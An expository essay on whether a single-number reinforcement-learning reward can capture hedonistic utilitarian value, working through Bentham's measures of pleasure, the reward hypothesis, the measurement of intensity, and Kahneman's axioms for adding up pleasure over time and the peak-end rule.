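# Whether a Scalar Reward Can Represent Utilitarian Value

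## Bentham's four measures of a pleasure and the reward formula

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by how much good they do for everyone they affect. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the good is pleasure and the bad is pain, and it needs quantities to settle when one pleasure is worth more than another. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, also uses quantities of good and bad. It studies agents that learn from experience which actions lead to high scores, and it describes an agent's goal by attaching a reward to each step of that experience. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single real number rather than a list of numbers. The question of whether such rewards can express everything a utilitarian counts is about the value of things in the world, not about whether a machine enjoys receiving a high reward.

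The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham devoted the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) to measuring pleasures and pains. He wrote that the value of a single pleasure to a single person depends on four circumstances: its intensity, its duration, its certainty or uncertainty, and its propinquity or remoteness (how soon it comes). Two more apply when we judge the act that produces the pleasure. Fecundity is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. Bentham added that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. The seventh circumstance is extent, the number of people affected.

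Paragraph V of the chapter turns the list into a procedure. The assessor starts with one of the people whom the act affects most directly and records the value of each pleasure and pain that it seems to produce at first, then of those that come afterwards. The later ones account for fecundity and purity, since a later pleasure adds to the fecundity of an earlier pleasure and to the impurity of an earlier pain. Subtracting the total value of the pains from that of the pleasures gives the balance for that person. The assessor repeats this for everyone affected and adds up the good balances and the bad ones separately. The difference between the two totals gives the general tendency of the act for the community.

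Bentham did not expect anyone to go through this whole procedure before every moral judgment or every act of a legislature or court. He asked people to keep it in view, and thought their deliberations would become more exact the closer they came to it. He also denied that the procedure was new. In the chapter's one example from ordinary life, he pointed out that buyers of land already pay more for an estate the longer they will hold it, the surer they are of getting it and the sooner they get it. The price therefore reflects three of the four circumstances. It leaves out intensity, the hardest to measure, because intensity depends on what each owner will do with the land, and nobody can estimate it until the particular pleasures are in view.

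The chapter has a gap in its arithmetic too. Bentham tells the reader to add up the values of different pleasures, but he gives no rule for combining intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity into the value of a single pleasure. Later writers have mostly multiplied. Suppose a person can have one of two things:

- Option A gives a pleasure of intensity 4 for 3 hours, with probability 0.5, tomorrow.
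- Option B gives a pleasure of intensity 2 for 5 hours, for certain, in ten days.

If we multiply the first three quantities and ignore the date, A is worth 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 and B is worth 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, so B is better. Including the date could change this, depending on the rule we use. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) divide the expected value by the remoteness, for the sake of argument. If we count remoteness in days, A stays at 6 and B drops to 1, so A is better. Nothing in the chapter supports that rule over one that discounts later pleasures less steeply.

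### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a conference discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. Sutton claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single-number signal that the agent receives. Researchers in the field dispute the hypothesis's standing. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the subject.

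Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave the hypothesis a precise form, in order to find out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. In their set-up an agent observes something, acts, observes again, acts again, and so on. The record of what it observed and did is a history. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. In the most familiar version of the formula, the value of a policy over n steps is:

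V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ ]

In the formula, π (pi) is the policy and V(π) is its value. The rewards for steps 1 to n are r₁ to rₙ. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step before it, so the third reward is multiplied by γ twice. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference. The sum inside the brackets is the return of one history. E stands for expectation, which here is the average return over every history the policy could lead to, weighted by probability.

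Bowling and colleagues use a more general version, in which the discount factor may differ from one step to the next. To define maximising when there is no last step, they count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its value is never lower.

### Matching the list to the formula

Each step lasts one hour. If A succeeds, tomorrow has three steps with a reward of 4 each, and every other step has a reward of 0, so the return is 12. If A fails, the return is 0. Each history has probability 0.5, so A's expected return is 6. B is certain to produce a history with five rewards of 2, so its expected return is 10. With γ = 1, the formula gives the same totals as the multiplication.

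| Circumstance | Where it goes in the formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The size of each reward | 4 for A, 2 for B |
| Duration | The number of steps that carry the reward | 3 for A, 5 for B |
| Certainty | The probabilities behind the expectation E | 0.5 for A, 1 for B |
| Propinquity | The powers of γ | 1 day for A, 10 days for B |
| Fecundity and purity | Rewards at later steps, positive or negative | None so far |
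| Extent | No symbol of its own | One person |

Duration no longer appears as a factor because the sum over steps already accounts for it. The size of each reward therefore depends on the length of a step. With half-hour steps, the rewards would have to be halved to 2 for A and 1 for B, or both totals would double.

Fecundity and purity need no special treatment either. If A succeeds, suppose it also causes a headache of intensity −1 for two hours. Bentham would count this among the later pains, as the impurity of the first pleasure. In the formula, the headache adds two rewards of −1, which lower the return of that history from 12 to 10 and the expected return of A from 6 to 5.

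The formula fits propinquity less closely. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, A is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and B is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so their order reverses. But the usual reason for including γ has little to do with how people value pleasures. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) introduce discounting because a plain sum of rewards causes problems when a task has no final step. A utilitarian has no such reason to prefer tomorrow's pleasure to next week's, and Henry Sidgwick, one of Bentham's successors, denied that nearness in time matters in itself. The formula can represent propinquity, but setting γ below 1 for mathematical convenience also means taking the ethical position that sooner pleasures count for more.

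Extent is the only circumstance for which the formula has no symbol, because the formula contains a single stream of rewards and does not represent separate people. To count more than one person, someone has to add up their pleasures and pains at each step before writing down the reward. Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* proposed scoring a situation by a weighted sum of each person's pleasure, in which equal weights give Bentham's version. If A pleased two people equally and B pleased only one, the undiscounted totals would be 12 for A and 10 for B, so A would rank higher.

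### Two earlier comparisons

According to *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a 2004 paper by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen turned this arithmetic into an algorithm. It multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each person affected, and repeats the calculation for each available action. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the simpler program the three built, called JEREMY. For each person, the user chose one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two scores, added up the products for each action and displayed the action with the highest total.

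JEREMY had no separate entry for duration, which changes the recommendation in the running example. If A is entered as very pleasurable and somewhat likely, it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. If B is entered as somewhat pleasurable and very likely, it scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The program would recommend A, although B is well ahead when duration is included. Leaving out duration would only produce a tie if B, which is certain, could be given a likelihood of 1, but JEREMY's highest likelihood is 0.8.

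JEREMY applied a utilitarian rule that its programmers had chosen. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) made the bolder claim that the mathematics of reinforcement learning already commits an agent to hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever available act produces the most pleasure. She based this claim on parallels between the utilitarian and the designer of a learning agent. Both avoid defining the good in terms of itself by choosing a non-moral signal, which is pleasure for the utilitarian and reward for the designer. Both then judge an action by the total they expect it to bring in the long run, and in both cases people disagree about how long that run should be.

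These parallels are real, but they concern form. A program rewarded for winning at chess maximises expected return without taking anyone's pleasure into account. Roff herself notes that utilitarianism is not egoism, and that whether a learning agent serves what we value depends on how its designers write the reward function. Her argument supports the claim that a utilitarian calculation can take the form of the reward formula better than it supports the claim that whatever uses the formula is a utilitarian. Treating reward as the agent's own pleasure is also doubtful. In the discussion Taha reports, Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward and pleasure are related, though the session did distinguish them: an athlete may endure painful training for a later goal.

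### Three meanings of "represent"

To represent a theory's judgments of value is to assign numbers so that the better option always gets the higher number, even when the options are lotteries. A lottery, such as option A, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Including lotteries makes the requirement much more demanding than ranking alone. Suppose someone scored A at 9 instead of the original 6 and kept B at 10. B would still rank above A, as it should. But an 80% chance of B is worth 8, so it would now rank below A, whereas under the original scores it ranked above A.

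Even with this definition, "a reward can represent utilitarian value" may mean any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Representing value with a scalar may mean assigning a number to every whole history so that the expected number ranks all lotteries over histories correctly. Bowling and colleagues use John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that this is possible exactly when the ranking meets four conditions of rational choice. The number can depend on anything in the history, including the order of events or a promise made at the start.

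To say that a scalar reward can represent value may mean that each step can be given a number so that the numbers, discounted if need be, add up to the value of the history. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define a step's reward as the change it makes to the value of the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that came before, however, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, they prove that the ranking has to meet a fifth condition.

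Suppose someone holds that three hours with intensities 1, 2, 3 are better than three hours with intensities 3, 2, 1, because things get better instead of worse. The same person naturally holds that 3, 3, 3 is better than 1, 1, 1. Numbers for whole histories can represent both judgments, such as 7 for the rising hours, 6 for the falling hours, 9 for the steady 3s and 3 for the steady 1s. A reward that depends only on the current hour's intensity, with a constant discount factor γ, cannot represent both. If γ is 1, the rising and falling hours have the same total. If γ is below 1, the rising hours have the higher total only when intensity 1 earns a higher reward than intensity 3, and in that case 1, 1, 1 beats 3, 3, 3.

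Finally, it may mean that an agent that maximises the number will do what the theory recommends. This depends on the theory's account of right action as well as its account of value. A theory that requires only a good enough result may permit A even though B is worth more. On a theory that forbids killing, five survivors may be a better outcome than one, but it is still wrong to kill one person to save the five. Anderson and colleagues abandoned hedonistic act utilitarianism because of such a case, since they thought most ethicists would reject a theory that permits the killing. They turned to a theory with several duties, in which intensity, duration and the number of people affected help determine how far an act satisfies or violates each duty.

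Abel and Ho (2026) go further in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning only from the preferences over ways of acting that the whole reward function expresses. Multiplying every reward in the running example by ten makes A worth 60 and B worth 100, but changes no choice. A hedonist can accept that the choice of unit is arbitrary. But the 4 and the 2 in the example are supposed to measure how good the two experiences feel, so a hedonist will find it harder to accept that the numbers represent only preferences over behaviour.

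## Putting the intensity of pleasure and pain on one scale

In the running example, option A gives a pleasure of intensity 4 and option B one of intensity 2. We have not yet explained where these numbers come from. Multiplying them by hours assumes that they carry more information than the fact that A feels better than B while it lasts. How much more depends on which changes to the numbers would leave every verdict the same.

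Suppose a person can have either one hour at intensity 5 or three hours at intensity 1. The totals are 5 and 3, so the single hour is better. If we add 2 to every hour's intensity, as we add 273 to convert degrees Celsius to kelvins, the totals become 7 and 9. The three hours are now better, even though the experiences haven't changed.

The order reverses because the shift adds 2 per hour and one option has more hours. If the person who chooses the single hour feels nothing in particular for the next two, and we add 2 to those hours as well, the totals are 11 and 9 and the original order holds. In general, adding a constant c to every reward raises the undiscounted return of an n-step history by c × n. When all histories have the same number of steps, their returns rise equally and no choice changes. The same is true when histories never end and the discount factor γ is constant and below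 1, because every return rises by c/(1 − γ). The position of zero matters when one history ends sooner than another, or when the assessor leaves some hours out of the sum.

Designers of learning agents face the same effect. An agent that gets −1 for every step it spends in a maze does best to leave as quickly as it can. If the designer adds 2 to each reward, the agent gets +1 for every step and does best to stay in the maze as long as it can.

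Three types of scale differ in what the numbers tell us:

| Scale | What is arbitrary | Example | What it lets us say about pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Everything except the order | Places in a race | This one is more intense than that one |
| Interval | The zero and the unit | Celsius temperature | This difference in intensity is twice that one |
| Ratio | The unit only | Length | This pleasure is twice as intense as that one |

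An ordinal scale is too weak for adding up intensity over time. Two hours at intensity 3 total 6, which is more than one hour at 5. Squaring the intensities keeps them in the same order, but the totals become 18 and 25, so the single hour now has the higher total. An interval scale is enough if every option lasts equally long, but comparing episodes of different lengths requires a ratio scale. The unit can be arbitrary for one person, but adding up the pleasures of several people requires a unit common to all of them.

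### Measuring pleasure with time

In 1871 an anonymous reviewer in the *Saturday Review* attacked the economist William Stanley Jevons for treating pleasure mathematically. Skyrms and Narens (2019) quote the passage in *Measuring the hedonimeter*. The reviewer agreed that we can tell when one pleasure is greater than another, but denied that this helped, because applying mathematics would require us to say, for example, that the pleasure of eating a beefsteak is to that of drinking a glass of beer "as five to four". The reviewer saw no particular meaning in such a statement, and complained that Jevons had just used letters for the quantities. In modern terms, the reviewer accepted an ordinal scale of pleasure and asked what could justify a ratio scale.

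The economist Francis Edgeworth quoted this review in his *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). In the same book he imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continually register the height of a person's pleasure. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) quotes his description. The instrument traces a curve on a surface moving at constant speed, and the quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero-line. A longer extract, on a page of quotations headed *hedonimetry*, describes an index that flickers with the passions, stays near zero for hours or springs up for a moment "towards infinity". If we take "infinity" literally, that reading could not be a reward, because a reward is a finite number.

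Edgeworth's instrument shows how a reading would be used, but the reviewer could still ask how to mark the dial. Moving the zero-line changes the area under a long curve more than under a short one, and stretching the upper part of the dial changes the areas in other ways.

Skyrms and Narens answer by adapting von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for measuring preferences, in which a person compares lotteries. Someone who is indifferent between getting M for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B must value M at two-thirds of the value of A plus one-third of the value of B. The comparisons yield an interval scale, because preferences between lotteries don't determine where the zero is.

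The adapted version replaces chance with time. A person compares episodes of equal length, say an hour. An hour with 40 minutes at intensity A and 20 minutes at intensity B takes the place of the lottery. If the person finds it exactly as good as an hour at a steady intensity M, then M lies two-thirds of the way from B to A. M is 8 if we label A as 10 and B as 4, and 2/3 if we label them 1 and 0. Both labellings fit the person's judgements, so this first stage also yields only an interval scale.

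The second stage lets the episodes vary in length. Two episodes can follow one another to make a longer one, and their values add up as the lengths of two rods do when laid end to end. Unlike the lotteries, this stage includes a null episode, which lasts no time. Its value must be zero whatever intensities we are measuring. An intensity is therefore zero if any stretch of it is worth as much as the null episode. A person could look for this intensity by asking whether an extra hour of it would make a day better, worse or neither. We can no longer add 2 to every intensity, because an hour that makes no difference to the day would then count as an improvement. Skyrms and Narens suggest that this zero can mark the utilitarian's boundary between pleasure and pain.

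The reviewer's sentence now has a meaning. The pleasure of the steak is 1.25 times as intense as that of the beer if four minutes of the steak are worth exactly as much as five minutes of the beer.

Skyrms and Narens concede that three of the method's assumptions are psychologically questionable. Completeness requires the person to be able to compare every pair of episodes. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in value. The Archimedean property means, roughly, that enough of a mild pleasure can outweigh any intense one, which believers in higher pleasures deny. The person must also take proper account of how long each episode lasts, but Kahneman and colleagues found that people looking back on an unpleasant episode largely ignore its duration. Someone comparing episodes from memory could therefore produce a consistent scale that measures something other than the pleasure felt at the time.

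### Whether pleasure and pain share a dimension

In the reward formula, a reward of −3 cancels a reward of 3, so a hedonist who uses it has to say when a pain is as bad as a given pleasure is good. Skyrms and Narens quote a test for this from Bentham's manuscripts. Two pains are equal if a person has no preference about which one to escape. A pleasure and a pain are equal if a person has no preference between having both and having neither.

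The second test already uses the null episode. If an hour of pleasure followed by an hour of pain is exactly as good as having neither, their values add up to zero, so one is the negative of the other. The test only requires the person to be willing to trade pleasure and pain, even if they don't feel like more and less of the same thing.

Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and distress to hot and cold. Pleasure and distress differ in quality, so a scale from extreme pleasure to extreme distress is two scales that meet at a distinctive neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". They illustrate this with two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. A person who puts one hand in each eventually reports that both hands feel alike, neither hot nor cold, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling.

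This gives a second way to find the zero, by noticing how a moment feels instead of asking what an extra hour would be worth. The two methods might give different zeros, since a person could find an hour neutral and still be glad to have an extra one like it, perhaps because it is an hour of being alive. Kahneman and colleagues rule this out by assuming that adding a neutral stretch never changes an episode's total value. A hedonist should accept that assumption, because an hour with no pleasure or pain contains nothing a hedonist counts as good or bad, but someone who values other things may reject it.

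In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to picturing valence as a single line with a midpoint. Valence is the good or bad aspect that emotions, moods, pains and bodily pleasures share. He argues that positive and negative valence are two separate magnitudes in the brain. In what he calls a huge simplification, positive valence involves networks that link the ventral striatum with parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, while negative valence mostly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. But he also holds that the brain can compare the two directly and trade one off against the other.

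That last point is compatible with a scalar. If an hour contains p units of positive valence and n units of negative valence, and one unit of negative valence cancels k units of positive valence, the hour is worth p − kn. With k = 1, an hour with p = 5 and n = 3 is worth 2, the same as an hour with p = 2 and n = 0. With k = 2, the first hour is worth −1 and the second is still worth 2. Combining the two magnitudes therefore requires knowing the exchange rate k, and Bentham's second test is a way of finding it.

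The rate at which a person trades pleasure for pain might not be constant. Suppose someone accepts 1 unit of pleasure for 1 unit of pain but demands 10 units of pleasure for 5 units of pain. If the pleasure scale is correct, the pain labelled 5 should have been labelled 10. Skyrms and Narens ask about a harder case, in which a person prefers a pleasure with a little pain in it to the same pleasure without the pain. Bentham could reply that the pain makes the pleasure more intense. Even if he is wrong, we could still give each combination of pleasure and pain its own number, but we couldn't calculate it by subtracting the pain from the pleasure.

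A single reward number cannot distinguish an hour with no feeling from an hour with equal amounts of pleasure and pain, because both receive a reward of 0. This does not matter to a hedonist who cares only about the balance and so considers the two hours equally good. Anyone who thinks that pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure has to apply the extra weight before combining the two magnitudes into one number.

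Research on the brain can't be relied on to prove that a common scale exists. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, distinguishes two claims that researchers make when they say that value comes in a single currency. One is that a single quantity can describe the pattern of an agent's choices, and the other is that the process producing those choices represents such a quantity. Giant sea slugs, for example, eat almost any animal matter they run into but don't eat their own eggs while laying them. This behaviour makes evolutionary sense, but no part of the slug compares the value of a meal with that of its offspring. A hormone released during laying stops the mouth from moving.

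Evidence for the second claim may still have little to do with pleasure. Spurrett describes experiments by Shizgal and Conover in which rats chose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of their separate values, and the experimenters inferred that the brain represents both on a single dimension. But a single scale need not involve pleasure, since a chess program also scores every position on one. Conversely, a utilitarian can put pleasure and pain on one scale even if Carruthers is right about the brain, as long as people's considered comparisons between the two are consistent.

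### Bentham's happiness as a list of numbers

The economist Warke (2000) argues in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* that Bentham regarded happiness as a vector, a list with a separate entry for each type of pleasure and pain, and did not want a single dimension. Each entry has a dose, which is its duration discounted for uncertainty and delay. Each person also has an intensity weight for each type, which measures how strongly they respond to it.

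In Warke's example, two friends, Ben and Geri, are choosing between an exhibition of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and a smaller one by Ansel Adams. Some of Mapplethorpe's subjects offend Ben's religious feelings.

| Type | Dose, Mapplethorpe | Dose, Adams | Ben's weight | Geri's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of the eye | 12 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pleasure of friendship | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
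| Pain of impiety | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If we ignore the weights and subtract the pain from the pleasure, Adams scores 12 and Mapplethorpe scores 10. With the weights, Ben gets 9 from Adams and 6.8 from Mapplethorpe, while Geri gets 6 from Adams and 7.2 from Mapplethorpe. The same doses of pleasure and pain therefore make Adams better for Ben and Mapplethorpe better for Geri.

But the calculation ends with one number per person for each exhibition, because multiplying by precise weights and adding the results turns a vector of any length into a scalar. Warke draws a stronger conclusion from the weights' imprecision. Bentham wrote in 1822 that intensity, unlike the other circumstances, is "not susceptible of precise expression". Suppose all we know of Ben's weight for impiety is that it lies between −0.1 and −0.5. At −0.1, his total for Mapplethorpe is 10 and he prefers it to Adams. At −0.225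 the two are equal, and at −0.5 he prefers Adams. If his weight has no exact value within that range, there is no fact about which exhibition would make him happier.

Warke's reading of Bentham is only partly convincing. Warke cites Bentham's remark that the elements of happiness are individual pleasures and exemptions from individual pains, and concludes that different types have no common measure. The remark shows that happiness has many parts, but those parts could still be comparable. Bentham's test of whether a person would as soon have both a pleasure and a pain as neither seems designed to compare them, and when he tells readers to sum up the values of all the pleasures and all the pains, he assumes that the comparison works. The point about imprecision still holds, because a reward has to be a definite number even when the person whose pleasure it represents could not settle on one.

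### Readings from people, brains and machines

Kahneman and colleagues reject the view that private feelings can't be measured. In experiments they describe, people watching short films moved a sliding knob to record how pleasant or unpleasant each moment was. Others held a hand in cold water and rated their pain from 0 (none) to 14 (intolerable). Patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. Afterwards, the patients and their physicians rated the overall discomfort, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.67. This is evidence that the reports aren't arbitrary, but it is far from showing that two patients who both report an 8 feel the same discomfort.

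Raw ratings may make poor rewards because their zero can be in the wrong place and their spacing can be uneven. Suppose a survey asks people to rate each hour from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. If we used the answers as rewards, three mildly unpleasant hours at 4 would total 12, more than one very pleasant hour at 9. Subtracting 5 from each rating changes the totals to −3 and 4, which puts them in the right order. Even with the right zero, a pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. Kahneman and colleagues therefore assume only that the ratings are in the right order and have a meaningful zero. They prove that, if the evaluations of whole episodes meet certain conditions, some rescaling of the ratings turns them into a ratio scale. For instance, if one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, the rescaled 8 must be three times the rescaled 4.

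Neuropsychological measures of utility could use brain signals instead of people's reports. Fumagalli (2019) argues in *(F)utility Exposed* that attempts to make such measures accurate face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that even if these problems were solved, the measures still could not directly inform judgments of welfare.

Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, a preprint by an undergraduate at University College London, sets out the steps at which such an inference can fail. It uses a reinforcement learning model in which the brain keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from a state s, and corrects the estimate by a prediction error:

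δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles δ in simple learning experiments. An unexpected treat produces a burst of activity. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the treat, the burst moves to the cue, and the treat produces little or no response. If the treat then fails to arrive, activity dips below its usual level.

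Suppose the treat is worth 4 and no further reward follows. If it comes as a complete surprise, V(s) is 0 and δ is 4. If the animal fully expects it, V(s) is 4 and δ is 0. A hedonimeter wired to these neurons would show no pleasure whenever a pleasure was fully expected. A signal that tracks V(s) wouldn't solve the problem, because V(s) is an estimate of future rewards, not a measure of how the present moment feels.

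Zhu models a brain signal as an increasing function of the quantity behind it, plus noise. An increasing function preserves order but not necessarily the zero point or the spacing between values, so even a noiseless signal would give us only an ordinal scale until someone worked out the function. The obvious way to do that is to compare the signal with what people report.

Even the right scale for valence might measure more than felt pleasure and pain. According to Carruthers, unconscious states can have valence, as when an unnoticed memory of a holiday is positive enough to pull our attention away from work. He also argues that valence represents adaptive value, roughly what helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. On this view, a perfect measure of valence could register a state before anyone felt it. A hedonist who counts only felt pleasure would have to exclude such readings, and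 would need evidence about consciousness to identify them.

Zhu applies a similar point to addiction. In one model, a person has a long-run utility and a short-run utility, and acts on a weighted average of the two. Suppose taking a drug has a long-run utility of −5 and a short-run utility of 4. If the long-run utility has a weight of 0.8, the average is −3.2 and the person abstains. If the sight of the drug reduces that weight to 0.3, the average is 1.3 and the person takes it. Brain data may support the claim that the weight has changed, but to call the second choice a mistake, we must also judge that the long-run utility is the one that measures the person's good. A rival model, in which the drug really has become more valuable to the person, might fit the same choices and brain data.

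An artificial agent's reward signal is far easier to read, because a designer wrote it down. Zhu argues that it is still only a quantity in a computation, and that it measures welfare only given a separate theory of what welfare is. For example, suppose two copies of a program perform a task that always lasts ten steps. The first copy receives rewards between −1 and 0, and the second receives the same rewards plus 1. This raises the total reward of every history by exactly 10, so the same policies are best for both copies. If positive rewards were pleasures and negative rewards were pains, the first copy would never have a pleasant moment and the second would never have a painful one, even though their rewards differ only by a constant that the designer could have left out.

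## Adding up pleasure over its duration

In the running example, option A, if it succeeds, gives pleasure at a constant intensity of 4 for three hours, for a total of 12. Most pleasures vary in intensity, so we can divide the episode into short steps, multiply the intensity of each step by its length and add up the results. As the steps get shorter, this sum approaches the integral of intensity over time, which is the area under the curve that Edgeworth's hedonimeter would draw. The undiscounted return in the reward formula is the same kind of sum.

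A person could also judge an evening by its best moment, its average pleasure or its ending. Kahneman and colleagues worked out which assumptions about episodes we have to accept for the integral to rank them correctly. They offered these assumptions as standards for evaluating episodes, not as a description of how people evaluate them, and only for cases where we have already decided that pleasure and pain are what matters.

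### When the integral is the right measure

A utility profile gives the intensity at every moment of an episode, counting from the episode's start. If f and g are profiles, f & g is the profile that runs through f and then through g. We write f ≽ g when f is at least as good as g, f ≻ g when f is better, and f ~ g when they are equally good. The symbol 0 stands for a neutral stretch of any length. The theory has three main axioms:

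| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stretches | Adding neutral time before or after a profile leaves its value unchanged | f & 0 ~ f ~ 0 & f |
| Better moments | Raising the intensity at any moment never makes a profile worse | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
| Replacement | Replacing part of a profile with something better makes the whole better | If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g; likewise with ≻ |

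The argument for adding up pleasure over time depends mainly on the replacement axiom. Under this axiom, if one morning's profile is better than another's, it remains better when the same afternoon follows both, however good or bad that afternoon is. Economists call this property separability.

The theorem also needs some background conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of profiles and be consistent, small enough changes in intensity must never reverse a strict preference, and there must be some longest possible duration. Given these conditions, the three axioms hold if and only if there is a continuous function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that

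f ≽ g exactly when ∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt

Each integral covers the full duration of its profile. The function v is unique except for the choice of unit, so the rescaled intensities form a ratio scale.

The theorem therefore does not justify integrating people's raw ratings over time, because the spacing between ratings has to come from v. Suppose again that one minute of pain rated 8 is as bad as three minutes rated 4, and compare two minutes at 8 with five minutes at 4. The raw ratings total 16 and 20, so the five minutes at 4 come out worse. If we rescale the ratings to match this equivalence, so that a 4 counts as 1 and an 8 counts as 3, the totals are 6 and 5, and the two minutes at 8 are worse.

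Adding neutral time doesn't change a profile's value, so the proof first uses it to extend every profile to the longest possible duration. We then divide this duration into n equal intervals, where n is at least 3, and consider only profiles whose intensity is constant within each interval. Such a profile is a list (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). By the replacement axiom, if two lists share a beginning or ending, the shared part doesn't affect which list is better. A 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that we can rank the lists by a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where each interval has its own function. We can set every function to 0 at neutral intensity.

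These functions are all the same. The list (x, 0, …, 0) is a stretch at intensity x followed by neutral time, and (0, …, 0, x) is the same stretch preceded by neutral time. Both are worth as much as the stretch alone, so V₁(x) = Vₙ(x), and the same argument applies to the intervals in between. Dividing this common function by the length of an interval gives v. Shorter intervals let us approximate profiles that change more often, and by continuity, the sum becomes an integral in the limit.

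The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. Hours at intensities 1, 2, 3 are worth the same as hours at 3, 2, 1, because only the time at each intensity counts. This isn't itself an axiom, but anyone who rejects it can identify the axiom they disagree with. If earlier pleasures counted for more, a neutral hour before a pleasure would reduce its value, contrary to the neutral-stretch axiom. Judging episodes by their average intensity breaks the same axiom, because adding a neutral hour after an hour at 6 lowers the average to 3.

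We can do without v if differences between the ratings are already meaningful. Kahneman and colleagues express this in a fourth axiom, which says that raising the intensity by the same amount for the same length of time in two profiles doesn't change their order. They prove that this axiom and the ones on neutral stretches and better moments hold if and only if the plain integral ∫ f(t) dt ranks the profiles. To see why, take two copies of a profile with one hour at x and one neutral hour. Add ε to the neutral hour in one copy and to the hour at x in the other. The two must still be equally good, so v(x) + v(ε) = v(x + ε). A function that never decreases can satisfy this only if its graph is a straight line through zero. The pain ratings above don't satisfy it, since v(4) + v(4) is 2 and v(8) is 3.

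Both theorems concern only the order of episodes that are certain to happen, and any increasing function of the integral gives the same order. Rescoring option A showed that getting this order right is not enough to rank lotteries correctly. Kahneman and colleagues single out the integral itself, up to its unit, by adding an axiom that the total utility of two consecutive episodes is the sum of their separate totals. That axiom is about combining episodes over time and doesn't cover lotteries either.

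### Peaks, endings and duration

According to the peak-end rule, people who look back on an episode often judge it by something close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by the integral of pleasure over time. For example, a painful medical procedure might have two versions, with pain rated every minute. The long version is the short one followed by two milder minutes.

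| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 4, 8, 7 | 4, 8, 7, 3, 1 |
| Total pain | 19 | 23 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5 | (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 |
| Average over all minutes | 6.3 | 4.6 |

If we integrate pleasure over time, the long version is worse than the short one, with a return of −23 rather than −19. Rescaling with v cannot make the long version better, because v never gives pain a positive value. Under the peak-end rule, however, the long version counts as much milder.

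Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the rule in 1993 with sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about 120 seconds, and each viewer saw the short version of half the films and the long version of the rest. The viewers recorded their feelings throughout each film and then rated how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall. Kahneman and colleagues report that these ratings had a mean correlation with the peak-end average of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. With the peak-end average held constant, the correlations with duration were 0.06 and −0.02.

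The viewers may have thought the question was about each film's most extreme moment, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They asked people to help choose unpleasant clips for a videotape that would cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible overall. Duration had no effect on how people ranked the clips in this experiment either.

In the colonoscopy study, the procedure lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Its duration correlated with patients' overall ratings at only 0.03, while the peak-end average correlated with them at 0.67. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute in place of the patient, and the peak-end average of these estimates predicted the patients' later evaluations just as well, at 0.71. Physicians also neglected duration, which correlated at 0.05 with their opinions on whether a patient should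 have had more anaesthetic.

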